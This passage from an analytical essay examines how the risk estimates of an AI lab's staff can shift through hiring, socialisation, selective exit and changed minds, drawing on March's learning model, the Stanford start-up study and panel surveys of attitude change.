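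Another option is to assume that two neighbouring groups are alike, for example that people hired in 2023 and 2024 arrived with the same views. This one assumption is enough to fix all three slopes. If the two cohorts actually differed by 1 point, each slope would be wrong by 1 point a year, or 10 points over a decade. Researchers cannot choose between such assumptions by checking which fits better, because each one, imposed alone, fits the data equally well. They can test the assumptions only by imposing several at once.

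Some statistical methods automatically choose among the answers that fit the data equally well. The intrinsic estimator picks the one with the smallest estimates overall, much like the fourth row of the table. Its results depend on details such as the number of survey dates and how researchers code the groups. Multilevel models, which treat the differences between cohorts as random, usually estimate almost no trend across cohorts. At a lab, this would mean assuming that the views of new recruits had not drifted, which is one of the things the analysis should test.

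The last row of the table gives a range instead of a single answer, because it is based only on assumptions about the direction of two effects. In this example, the range shows that later recruits were more worried, by 3 to 5 points for each later year of joining. Researchers can also measure the causes themselves, such as how much time recruits spend with worried colleagues. If the measured causes fully explain the effect of tenure, researchers can estimate the other two effects, but that condition is hard to meet.

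Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends, because only the slopes of the trends can't be separated. If every hire cohort had risen by 8 points in 2026 instead of 2, the extra 6 points would have to come from something that happened that year, under any assumption about the slopes. Likewise, if recruits always moved quickly in their first year and slowly afterwards, the slowdown would be visible.

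The demographer Norman Ryder thought trying to separate the three effects was a waste of time. Fosse and Winship (2023) develop his alternative, which is to describe how each cohort changes and how successive cohorts compare at the same age. At the invented lab, people two years into the job averaged 10 percent if hired in 2022, 15 percent if hired in 2023 and 20 percent if hired in 2024. These comparisons need no added assumption, but they don't identify causes, and selective exit can still distort them.

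### Theories in which both processes run at once

*The People Make the Place*, a 1987 article by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, explains an organisation's character mainly through turnover. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), organisations choose applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Over time the members become more alike without anyone having to persuade anyone else, and the organisation's character comes to reflect who they are, starting with its founder.

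Turnover and persuasion can both make a lab's staff more alike in their views. Suppose 20 employees put the risk at 5 percent, 60 at 20 percent and 20 at 35 percent. A later survey will find everyone at 20 percent if the 40 outliers quit, if they adopt their colleagues' estimate, or if they only claim to have adopted it. Tracking individuals would reveal the resignations, but it couldn't distinguish sincere agreement from pretence.

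*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organisation in which persuasion runs both ways between the organisation and its members. Reality consists of 30 facts, each randomly given one of two values. Each of the 50 members holds a right belief, a wrong belief or no belief about each fact. The organisation also has a "code", its official set of beliefs, which starts empty. A lab's nearest equivalent to the code is its stance on risk.

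In each period, wherever the code differs from a member's belief, the member adopts the code's version with probability p1, unless the code is still blank on that point. The code in turn moves towards the majority view among the members who know more than it does. If k is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code on some fact, minus the number who agree, the code changes with probability

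1 − (1 − p2)^k.

With p2 at 0.5 and k at 3, for instance, the code changes 87.5 percent of the time.

March repeated each simulation 80 times. When membership was fixed, everyone ended up with the same beliefs as the code, including its mistakes. Slower socialisation made the final beliefs more accurate, because members who hadn't yet conformed still knew things that could improve the code. Beliefs were most accurate when the code changed quickly and the members slowly.

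He then added turnover, replacing each member with probability p3 in each period by a recruit with random beliefs. Moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods when socialisation was fast, but turnover made it less accurate when socialisation was slow. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their beliefs were more varied, and a few recruits were right where the code was wrong.

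Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance level, because members who all agreed had nothing left to learn from one another. Replacing 10 percent of members each period was enough to keep the code moderately accurate.

March's model shows why turnover and updating by stayers can't be read as separate causes. A recruit who is right about something changes the organisation's code, which then changes the stayers' beliefs. In the accounting split, this counts as updating by stayers, even though it would not have happened without turnover.

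These results depend on several of March's assumptions that fit an AI lab poorly. Nobody in the model observes reality directly, whereas a lab's researchers test its systems themselves. Members leave at random, and recruits' beliefs are unrelated to the code. March noted that turnover would do much less good if the organisation chose recruits who already agreed with it. In the model, the organisation can also identify its better-informed members. Nobody can yet check who is right about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a lab may instead follow its most senior or most confident staff.

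Later versions of March's model changed some of these assumptions. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* added other features of real organisations and again found that a low level of turnover helped and offset the harm from strong socialisation. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) let members learn directly from one another, as colleagues at a lab do, and reported results that qualified March's conclusions as well as extending them.

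In *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006), Harrison and Carroll came closer to the problem of selective hiring and exit by simulating how an organisation's culture passes from one set of members to the next through hiring, socialisation and turnover. LaPlante (2006), in an article for Stanford's business school, lists the factors they included: how fast firms grow, how carefully they choose recruits who fit, how strongly managers and colleagues socialise those recruits, how many people leave, and how readily people who don't fit choose to leave. Harrison and Carroll call this last factor, a form of selective exit, alienation.

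They used the model to study mergers, which combine workforces with different cultures. Whether the cultures merged depended most on how selectively the firm hired, how management socialised staff, and alienation. So a uniform culture after a merger could reflect who joined, who changed or who left. Carroll cautioned LaPlante that the finding about alienation rests on specific assumptions in a theoretical model. The simulation can show that driving out misfits would make a culture uniform if people behaved as the model assumes, but not how often real firms become uniform that way.

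*The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (Carroll and Harrison, 2002) reports an earlier simulation of influence between individuals. Every member influences every other, and the strength of each tie changes with how culturally similar the two people are. The simulations varied the organisation's size, hiring selectivity and turnover, and compared ties initially based on when people had joined with ties initially set at random. The network settled into a stable pattern even as individuals came and went. As turnover rose, ties initially based on joining date strengthened the network and made influence more equal. That result depends on how members influence each other at the start, which outsiders can't observe at a lab.

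A stable average can therefore hide a lot of movement. Suppose a lab replaces a random fifth of its staff each January with recruits who put the risk at 10 percent, and by December everyone's estimate has moved halfway towards the official one of 20 percent. The December average settles at 18.3 percent. Each year after that, turnover lowers the average by 1.7 points and socialisation raises it by the same amount.

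The identity gives smaller figures, about +0.8 points for stayers and −0.8 for joiners, because the recruits have already risen from 10 to 15 percent by the time of the December survey. The survey therefore misses half of the effect of turnover and half of the effect of socialisation. Surveying recruits on their first day would capture the missing half of each.

### Traces of each process

A shock that reaches everyone at once, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, is one of the better chances to separate these processes. If people update on the news, their estimates should move within weeks, whenever they were hired. Hiring usually takes months to change the average estimate, and the timing of socialisation depends on when each recruit started, not on when the event happened. Resignations are harder to interpret, because alarmed employees may leave within days or wait for a bonus.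 A shock can also change what people feel free to say as quickly as it changes what they believe.

The spread of views among staff is a weaker clue. It can narrow because colleagues influence each other, the lab hires people who already agree, outliers leave, or people guard their answers. When staff update their views after an event, the spread may narrow or widen, depending on whether they draw the same lesson from it.

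The table lists the evidence each process should produce if it acts alone. The last column shows where another process can produce the same evidence.

| Process | Stayers' average | Joiners compared with stayers | Leavers' last answers compared with stayers' | Timing after a shared shock | Spread of views | Same trace as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on an event | Moves | Little gap if joiners know of the event | No gap | Within weeks, in all hire cohorts | Narrows or widens | Changed candour, if stayers' answers move quickly |
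| Socialisation | Moves, mainly among recent recruits | Gap shrinks with tenure | No gap | Follows start dates | Narrows | Hiring for agreement, if recruits are first surveyed late |
| Hiring for agreement | No change | Little gap from the first day | No gap | Follows hiring, usually over months | Narrows | Socialisation, if recruits are first surveyed late |
| Hiring for different views | No change unless recruits persuade stayers | Wide gap from the first day | No gap | Follows hiring, usually over months | Widens | Updating, if the survey doesn't track individuals |
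| Selective exit | No change | No particular gap | Wide gap | Days to months | Narrows if outliers leave | Updating, if the survey doesn't track individuals |
| Updating, then leaving before the next survey | Little change | No particular gap | No gap | Resignations rise after the shock | Little change in the answers | Resignations unrelated to risk |
| Changed candour | Reported average moves | Gap if recruits are more guarded | No particular gap | Often fast, especially after dismissals or new rules | Reported spread narrows if outliers hide their views | Updating or socialisation |

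## What the Stanford study of Silicon Valley start-ups found

In the mid-1990s, researchers at Stanford's business school asked the founders of young technology firms how they had originally meant to hire, motivate and manage their staff. They asked the firms' current chief executives how they meant to do so now, and they collected each firm's yearly staff turnover. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies could therefore compare how much a firm's ideas about employment had changed with how many of its people had left, a comparison outsiders can't yet make for AI labs. The study didn't cover ideas about catastrophic risk, so its results can only suggest what might happen at a lab whose stance on risk changes.

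### How the researchers measured a blueprint

The project covered firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. Each had at least ten employees and, with a few exceptions, was no more than ten years old. The team found 676 such firms in business directories in 1994, wrote to 250 of them and persuaded 109 to take part (Baron, Hannan and Burton, *Labor Pains*, 2001). Later rounds added 64 more, for a total of 173. Fewer than half of the firms the team contacted agreed to take part.

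At each firm, business and doctoral students interviewed the chief executive, the head of human resources, and a founder whom the chief executive had picked as the best source on the firm's origins. They interviewed the founder for about an hour and asked, among other things, whether the founder had started out with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". They asked the chief executive a parallel question about the present. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports on the first 100 firms, where about two-thirds of founders could describe some kind of blueprint and almost half had a very clear one. Others rejected the idea, including one who thought models cause start-ups to fail.

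The researchers found from the transcripts that the answers differed along three dimensions. Attachment is what keeps employees at the firm, whether an emotional bond, interesting work or money. Selection is what the firm looks for in recruits, whether skills for a particular task, long-term potential or cultural fit. Coordination and control is what keeps the work on track. Founders relied on colleagues and a shared culture, professional standards, formal procedures or their own direct supervision.

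A blueprint is a founder's or chief executive's combination of these choices. There are 36 possible combinations, but many founders chose one of five. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, gives their shares among the 154 founders whose answers were detailed enough to classify:

| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Coordination and control | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 32.5% |
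| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Emotional bond | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 3.9% |

The star blueprint resembles a university laboratory, and the commitment blueprint resembles a family. A founder who relied on money as the basis of attachment summed up his model as "you work, you get paid". Nearly all the remaining founders had models that differed from at least one of the five types on only one dimension.

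Two senior researchers classified the transcripts independently. If a speaker didn't clearly favour one option, they recorded a default answer, and the three defaults together make up the engineering blueprint. This rule could hide a change, since a founder and a successor who were both vague would appear to agree. It could also make a firm appear to have moved towards engineering just because a forthright founder had a vague successor. The types also came from the interviews. The 1996 paper had only four, with a single "factory" type where the later papers have bureaucracy and autocracy.

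The researchers tried to record the leaders' underlying ideas rather than what the firms did. A blueprint is therefore closer to the beliefs of a lab's decision-makers than to its official stance. The researchers did not ask employees whether they shared those ideas.

### Changes under the same leader and under a new one

Baron and colleagues report that, among firms that supplied turnover data, 57 percent of those that still had a founder as chief executive had kept their original blueprint on all three dimensions, compared with 23 percent of those run by a non-founder. A footnote gives 64.3 and 23.6 percent, perhaps for a wider set of firms. Twelve percent of founder-led firms had changed on two or more dimensions, compared with 40 percent of the others.

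Part of this gap may come from the interviews. At a founder-led firm, the same person could be describing both the original blueprint and the current one. People often remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. One person is also likely to use the same words in both answers, which makes it easier for a researcher to put them in the same category. At other firms, a founder and a successor with much the same approach might describe it differently enough for a researcher to record a change.

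Baron and colleagues give some evidence that founders weren't simply adjusting their memories to fit the firm as it now was. The blueprint a founder remembered predicted how heavily the firm relied on managers and administrators at the time of the interviews, whereas the current chief executive's blueprint didn't. If founders had been adjusting their memories, the chief executive's blueprint should have predicted this better. Some founders also admitted that their original ideas had been naive. But this evidence concerns the fit between a founder's memory and the firm's present structure. A founder who was still in charge could have remembered the structure correctly and still made the two blueprints sound more alike than they were.

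Faulty memory would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If a fifth of the founder-led firms that seemed unchanged had really changed, the 57 percent would fall to 46, still twice the 23 percent for other firms. To close the gap, 60 percent of the founder-led firms that seemed unchanged would have to be wrong. The founder-led figure is probably too high, but founders probably did change their blueprints less often than their successors.

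Even so, 43 percent of the founder-led firms in the turnover sample had changed their blueprint on at least one dimension. This is the project's closest measure of how often leaders changed their minds. It could be too low if founders misremembered the original plan, or too high if one founder described that plan and a co-founder now ran the firm, because the two may have disagreed from the beginning.

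Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, looked at a larger group of 156 firms and asked whether each had brought in a chief executive from outside:

| | Blueprint kept | Blueprint changed | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside chief executive | 63 | 33 | 34% |
| Outside chief executive | 18 | 42 | 70% |

Firms that hired an outsider at the top were about twice as likely to have changed their blueprint. But 33 of the 75 changes, or 44 percent, happened at firms that hadn't hired one. Some of those 33 firms had a founder who changed their mind, and others had promoted an insider with different ideas. The table doesn't separate the two groups, so it doesn't show how often anyone changed their mind.

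### Turnover after a change of blueprint

Of the 173 firms, 101 gave usable turnover figures, most for four periods between 1991 and 1995. This made 327 firm-periods, nearly all a year or half a year long. Average turnover was about 13 percent a year and the median was 10 percent, but figures ranged from zero to 100 percent. Most firms apparently measured turnover as the share of people present at the start of a period who had left by the end. This share is x, the leavers' share, in the identity that splits a change in average belief.

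Turnover was higher at firms whose blueprint had changed. Because a few firms lost far more staff than the rest, Baron and colleagues analysed the square root of turnover, which was 0.660 higher for each dimension that had changed. They multiplied 0.660 by three, squared the result and concluded that a firm that changed on all three dimensions would have turnover 3.92 points higher than a stable one.

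That calculation greatly understates their own finding. Their equation puts the square root of turnover at 2.594 for a firm with an unchanged blueprint, and the numbers have to be added together before squaring:

no dimension changed: 2.594² = 6.7 percent

three dimensions changed: (2.594 + 3 × 0.660)² = 4.574² = 20.9 percent.

The difference is about 14 points, more than three times the published figure. These percentages aren't in the paper, but they follow from its constant and slope. They describe a fairly typical firm. Average turnover would be about 3 points higher in both cases, because a few firms lose very many people, but the difference would stay the same.

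The link between blueprint change and turnover hardly weakened when the researchers controlled for the founder's blueprint and for the firm's age, size, industry, investors and changes of chief executive. In years when a chief executive arrived or left, the square root of turnover was 0.687 higher. Once the researchers accounted for blueprint change, that effect fell to 0.280, which could easily be chance, while the effect of blueprint change remained at 0.643 per dimension. A new chief executive may therefore unsettle staff mainly when the firm's blueprint changes too. But each firm has a single blueprint score for all its years, so the score may also reflect other lasting differences between firms that keep their staff and firms that lose them.

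Staff may react more strongly when the original leader makes the change. Among firms with similar changes of blueprint, turnover was somewhat higher where the first chief executive was still in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that employees expect founders to keep to the understanding on which they hired them, and accept a new approach more easily from a newcomer. Hannan and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in stock prices. The market value of listed firms that had changed their blueprint without hiring an outsider grew about 5 percent a month more slowly than that of stable firms. For firms that had changed their blueprint and hired an outsider, the figure was 3 percent. However, the turnover result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the gap between 3 and 5 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

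The effect also depended on what the firm changed from and to. Staff tended to leave firms that moved towards bureaucracy or autocracy, and firms that gave up a commitment or star blueprint for one that fitted none of the five types. In one version of the analysis, the square root of turnover was 2.65 higher at a firm that went from star to bureaucracy than at a firm that had always been a bureaucracy, and 0.95 higher at one that went from engineering to commitment. If the stable bureaucracy lost 9 percent of its staff a year, the other two would lose about 32 and 16 percent. The only firm in the sample that went from bureaucracy to engineering had unusually low turnover.

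Many of these comparisons rest on very few firms, and only one firm went from star to bureaucracy. But people are plausibly more likely to leave after a change they dislike, so an AI lab that became more cautious might lose fewer people, or different people, than one that relaxed its stance on risk.

The biggest weakness of the turnover results is that the researchers didn't know when a firm changed its blueprint. They had the founder's account of the beginning and the chief executive's account of 1994 or 1995. If a firm changed its blueprint in 1994, its turnover for 1991 still counts as turnover at a firm that changed. In that case, heavy turnover might have caused the change, as leaders tried a new approach to keep their staff.

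Baron and colleagues acknowledge that departures might have prompted the change of blueprint, but think it unlikely. Many of the people they interviewed described changes in a firm's culture as disruptive, and none described changing the culture because too many people were leaving. Some of the changes that went with the highest turnover, such as a move to autocracy, would also be a strange way to persuade people to stay. The researchers considered whether a crisis might have caused both, but the link remained after they allowed for lay-offs, financial and legal trouble, and changes of business strategy. This evidence makes it more likely that the new blueprint came first, although people trying to stem departures don't always choose sensible methods, and they may not mention a failed attempt to an interviewer.

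### The departure of the old guard

A change of blueprint could drive out long-serving employees, because the firm is no longer the one they joined, or recent recruits, because they expected the old blueprint that the firm was still known for. An AI lab would lose views from an earlier period if its long-serving staff left, and views it had only just gained if its recent recruits left.

The researchers didn't know who had left, so they looked at how long the remaining staff had been at each firm. For each dimension of the blueprint that had changed, the share of staff with six months or less at the firm was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower. These comparisons allow for a firm's age, size and recent turnover. At a firm that had changed on all three dimensions, the share of long-serving staff would be about 14 points lower than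 at a similar firm that hadn't changed.

The shortage of long-serving staff is the more informative result. If new recruits had been coming and going while the veterans stayed, there would be many newcomers but no shortage of veterans. The data therefore fit better with veterans leaving. The shortage also appeared when the researchers looked only at firms at least five years old, but they treat the finding as exploratory because it relies on a snapshot of each firm's staff rather than a record of individual departures.

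Baron and colleagues call the likely cause "old guard disenchantment", but the turnover figures don't measure how anyone felt, and they count resignations and dismissals together. Turnover also rose with the time since a firm first took venture capital, and the researchers suspect that the investors were helping to formalise firms and replace early employees. Some of the old guard may therefore have lost their jobs even though they were happy with the new approach.

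The project can't show how much of a change in belief came from turnover and how much from people changing their minds, because it measured how many people left but not what the leavers, joiners or stayers believed. A firm whose leavers had unusual views would look the same in its data as one whose leavers thought like everyone else.

Early employees may also matter more than their share of the staff would imply. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) studied American start-ups that lost an employee to premature death, which separates the effect of losing someone from the reasons people usually leave. Losing someone who had joined in the firm's first year reduced its revenue and employment for at least ten years, while losing a later joiner had a small and temporary effect. The study measured performance rather than influence over decisions. But if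 early employees at a lab also have unusual influence, their departure could change the beliefs behind its decisions much more than it changes the average belief among staff.

### How quickly a workforce is replaced

Small differences in turnover add up over several years. If a firm loses a share t of its staff each year, the share of an original group remaining after n years is (1 − t)^n, assuming everyone is equally likely to leave. At the Stanford sample's average turnover of 13 percent, 57 percent of the original staff remain after four years and 43 percent after six. Baron and colleagues compare this with turnover of 26 percent, one standard deviation above the average. At that rate, just under 30 percent remain after four years and 16 percent after six. They add that these results change little if turnover falls as people stay longer.

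The table applies the same formula to the turnover rates calculated from the Stanford equation, assuming each rate lasts four years. It shows how a change of blueprint could affect how many staff remember the firm's early days.

| Dimensions changed | Yearly turnover | Original staff remaining after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 76% |
| One | 10.6% | 64% |
| Two | 15.3% | 51% |
| Three | 20.9% | 39% |

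A stable firm would keep about twice as many of its original staff as one that had changed on every dimension. The true gap may be smaller, since departures could rise just after a change and then fall again. The data don't include the date of the change, so they can't show how long the effect lasts.

These figures differ from the original staff's share of the current workforce, which also depends on hiring. If a lab doubled in size every year and nobody left, its original staff would be only 6 percent of the workforce after four years. With annual turnover of 13 percent they would be 3.6 percent, and with 26 percent turnover, 1.9 percent. In a lab that grows this fast, recruits' views will usually affect the staff average more than the loss of early employees does, unless the early employees' views were very unusual.

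A low turnover rate limits how much departures could have shifted the average belief, but the people who stayed may still have changed their minds.

### What happened to firms that changed

Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001, which let them avoid part of the timing problem. They knew each firm's blueprint when it entered the study and counted only later failures, so a failure couldn't have caused an earlier change of blueprint. They defined failure as closing down, disappearing without trace, or being sold on terms that commentators saw as a defeat.

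Of the 154 firms in this analysis, 28 failed. In any given month, a firm that had changed its blueprint was about three times as likely to fail as a similar firm that had not, whether or not it had also hired an outside chief executive. Hiring an outsider without changing the blueprint had no clear effect.

With so few failures, both estimates are very uncertain. The published test statistics imply a 95 percent range of roughly 1.2 to 9 times the normal failure rate for firms that changed only their blueprint. For firms that only hired an outsider, the range is about one-sixth to nearly five times the normal rate. The evidence that changing a blueprint is dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that changing a leader isn't.

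Neither kind of change had a clear effect on whether a firm went public. Of the 119 private firms in that analysis, 42 went public. The slower growth in market value appeared only after firms had gone public.

Firms in trouble may have been more likely both to change their blueprint and to fail. Hannan and colleagues found that only a firm's industry, revenue and age predicted a change, and they controlled for the first two when estimating the risk of failure. They also point out that firms that had changed their blueprint didn't have lower market values on the day they listed. If the change had been a sign of a deeper problem that investors could see, the price should have reflected it. This argument covers only firms healthy enough to list, so it doesn't rule out hidden trouble at the ones that failed.

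If changing a blueprint makes a firm more likely to fail, looking only at surviving firms will make blueprints seem more stable than they are. The Stanford sample included only firms that were in business in the mid-1990s, so it probably missed some that had changed their blueprint and closed. The same could be true of AI companies if a change of direction makes them more likely to close or sell themselves to a rival. Looking only at the companies that remain would then make it seem that leaders change course less often than they do.

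The founders' original ideas also affected the firms that survived. Besides the amount of administration, founders' blueprints predicted when a firm would list on the stock market and when someone other than a founder would take charge, according to Burton's summary of the project's earlier work. Sociologists call this lasting effect of a firm's early conditions "imprinting".

Imprinting makes it harder to infer what people at a firm believe from what the firm does. The size of a firm's administration reflected what a founder had once wanted, even if the current chief executive wanted something else. A lab might keep a safety policy from its early years after most of its staff and leaders have stopped believing in it, or keep a lax one after they have become worried. But an administration takes years to build or dismantle, while a lab can reverse its position on a bill in a day, so imprinting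 is more likely to affect a lab's committees, procedures and hiring criteria than its public statements.

### When founders die

The Stanford firms were more likely to have a new blueprint if a founder was no longer in charge. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, found what looks like the opposite in administrative data on American start-ups, which generally became less likely to change after a founder left.

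A founder may leave because the firm is about to change, or because it has failed to, so Kim and Kim also examined founders who died prematurely. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, start-ups were about 50 percent less likely to change after losing a founder, especially in a recession or a period of economic uncertainty. To change, a firm needs someone who can bring people and money together behind a new plan, and founders are often good at that. As one of the researchers told Murray, in *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, founders take some of the firm's capabilities with them when they go.

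The two sets of results may be compatible, since they measure different kinds of change. The Stanford study looked at how leaders thought about employment. The departures also differ. A board that replaces a founder can choose a successor who shares its plans, whereas after a sudden death the firm has to find a new leader whether or not anyone wanted a new direction. In the Stanford firms, a new chief executive may therefore sometimes have been the result of a decision to change rather than its cause. If a lab's stance shifted soon after its board removed the chief executive, the reason might be that influence had already passed to the board.

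*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper by Kim and Kim, found that employee turnover rose significantly after a founder's departure. The paper again used founders' premature deaths to isolate the effect. The rise was greater in older and larger start-ups. It was also greater among employees who had worked with the founder for longer, which fits the Stanford evidence on the old guard.

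But it fits less well with the idea that a change of leader unsettles staff mainly because the firm's approach changes too. If start-ups tend to change less after a founder dies, many of the people who leave are probably reacting to the loss of the founder rather than to a new direction. When long-serving staff follow a founder out of an AI lab, they may do so out of loyalty, whatever they think about the risk.

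## Groups in which changed minds and changed membership were both measured

The Stanford project didn't record individuals' views, but researchers have tracked them in four other groups: American adults, top executives, central bankers and the staff of a technology firm. None of these studies was about AI, and their evidence ranges from survey answers to the style of people's emails. Still, the results give a rough idea of how often people change their minds, and of when turnover matters more.

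### The general public

People who give different answers in two surveys may have changed their minds, misread a question or been in a different mood. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to separate lasting changes from temporary ones by studying people who answered the same questions three times.

They compared two models of how people answer. In the active updating model, people start from their last answer and adjust it:

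answer = previous answer + new influences.

Each adjustment carries over into later answers. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed tendency U and depart from it only temporarily:

answer = U + temporary influences.

The models predict different answers on the third survey. If people update, their second answer is the best predictor of their third, and the first adds no further information. If they are settled, both earlier answers are equally good estimates of U, so the best prediction is their average. Someone who puts a risk at 10 percent and then at 30 percent should next say about 30 percent under the updating model and about 20 percent under the settled one.

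Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer.

β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and is zero if people answer at random. The weight φ is 0.5 if everyone is settled and moves towards 1 as lasting changes become more common. The constant α accounts for any shift that everyone shares.

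They fitted the equation to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which followed three groups of American adults for four years each between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, so a recent answer predicted a later answer hardly better than an older one did.

One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If none of them had lastingly changed their minds, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third survey by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, had lastingly changed their minds.

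The true number is probably about twice that. People who have lastingly changed their minds should all repeat the new answer, but half of the others will do so anyway. If 37 of the 257 had lastingly changed their minds, we would expect 147 people to repeat the new answer (the 37 plus half of the other 220). Those 37 would still be only 1.6 percent of the sample in two years, and about one in seven of those whose answers changed. Kiley and Vaisey report lasting change of under 1 percent for most questions and no more than 5 percent for any. If they calculated those figures in the same way, the true figures should also be about twice as high.

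A lab that surveyed its staff only twice could therefore greatly overestimate how many had changed their minds. The average answer would be more reliable, because random errors mostly cancel out in a large group. But a shared mood, such as alarm in the week after an accident, would not cancel out, and only a later survey could show whether it lasted.

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) found even less updating. They used the same 183 questions, and their abstract gives a figure of more than 500 because it counts most of them once for each of the three groups. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of the resulting 536 sets of answers and the updating model in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. The only three questions that showed updating in all three groups were about reading a newspaper, having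 a gun at home and going to bars, none of which is an opinion. The follow-up shows that the earlier result doesn't depend on one statistical method, but it isn't independent evidence about the public because it uses the same data.

The exceptions are more relevant to AI. Kiley and Vaisey found updating on all six questions about gay rights, while Democratic and some Republican leaders were declaring support for gay marriage. Support for legalising marijuana was also changing considerably, but they found only weak updating on that question and attributed the shift mainly to younger generations replacing older ones.

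The question with the most updating was about confidence in the people running the executive branch. For the group surveyed from 2008 to 2012, a new president took office between the first and second surveys, and φ was 0.95. For the group surveyed entirely under Barack Obama, φ was 0.57. The wording stayed the same, but after the election people were judging a different administration. A question about the danger from AI is similar, since the systems people have in mind in 2026 are very different from those of 2023.

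The test can also miss a lasting change of mind when everyone's estimate shifts by the same amount, which would matter a great deal at a lab. Suppose three employees put the risk of a catastrophe at 10, 20 and 30 percent. An alarming event adds 10 points to each estimate before the second survey, and nobody changes again. All three have lastingly changed their minds, but the test would find no updating, because the equation fits their answers perfectly with φ at 0.5, β at 1 and α at 5.

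The follow-up method has the same weakness, because its settled model can allow the average to shift between surveys. This probably matters little for the public, since Vaisey and Kiley found that a version with no shift in the average still fitted 83 percent of the sets of answers acceptably. But at a lab, news that everyone hears on the same day could well move most people in the same direction. Comparing the stayers' average before and after would show this.

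Four years may also be too short to catch slow changes. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six longer-running surveys from five countries and 428 measures of attitudes, values and behaviour. He let each person's views follow a separate straight line over time, instead of assuming that they were either fixed or built step by step on the last answer. He concluded that adults keep changing in lasting ways, though the changes are small compared with the differences between people.

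Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides disagree less than it seems. Lersch's model fitted best for 297 of his 428 measures, and the settled model for 112. But the average person had moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would take someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 53rd.

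Lersch attributes lasting changes in people's views to new roles and surroundings, which fits other studies that found views shifting after major life transitions. Edelmann and colleagues note that he didn't measure those transitions directly. If he is right, starting work at an AI lab could change people's views more than an ordinary year would, so socialisation could be stronger at a fast-growing lab than the public surveys suggest.

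Edelmann and colleagues then set aside random fluctuation and compared the variation from people's individual trends with the variation from long-standing differences between people. Across 609 questions in seven surveys, individual trends accounted for a median of 9 percent of the combined variation, and never more than 26 percent. These figures are shares of variation, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. They mean that people's views at the outset explain far more about where they stand than anything that happened to them during the survey. The share from individual trends was usually higher when the researchers followed the same question for longer.

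On most of the questions where Kiley and Vaisey found a clear age difference, people under about 30 updated more than older people, so a young workforce might change its mind more readily. But Edelmann and colleagues found that individual change mattered less among university graduates than among other adults on more than 80 percent of the American questions. They suggest that university may settle people's views rather than leave them open to new information. If so, lab researchers, who are mostly highly educated, might be less likely than the public to change their minds. However, the questions covered subjects such as religion, abortion and public spending, on which many graduates have had opinions for years. Edelmann and colleagues expect more updating on new issues, such as vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

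### Top executives

A company can replace its leaders in a few years, whereas a country takes decades to replace its adult population. The March 2025 revision of *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, a working paper by Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2022), matched the highest-paid executives of large listed American companies (those in the S&P 1500 index) to voter records from 2008 to 2022. The matched data show both who joined or left an executive team and who changed party.

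They measured each team's political uniformity as the probability that two of its partisan executives, drawn at random, belonged to the same party. To see whether teams were more uniform than chance would produce, they randomly assigned parties to executives 1,000 times. In each of the three years they show (2008, 2015 and 2022), the real teams were more uniform on average than the teams in any simulation, and the gap widened markedly after 2015.

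They then split the increases in uniformity by cause. In years when a team became more uniform, turnover accounted for 91 percent of the increase and party switching for 4.5 percent. The remaining 4 percent came from executives who registered or voted in a primary for the first time.

Both hiring and departures contributed. New executives were more likely to share the party of the existing majority. Executives in the political minority were 2.6 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year than majority-party colleagues at the same firm. The average annual departure rate was 10.9 percent. The gap was small and statistically unclear before 2016 and more than four times as large afterwards.

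This is good evidence of selective exit, but the average effect is modest. If a lab had twenty employees whose views on risk differed from their colleagues', a difference of 2.6 points would mean one extra departure about every two years. Departures at that rate would take a long time to change the average belief of a large staff, though they could matter much sooner on an executive team of five.

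The finding probably extends beyond the very top of companies. Fos and colleagues cite a 2018 study of private equity firms by Bermiss and McDonald, who found that employees were more likely to leave if their politics differed from those dominant in their organisation.

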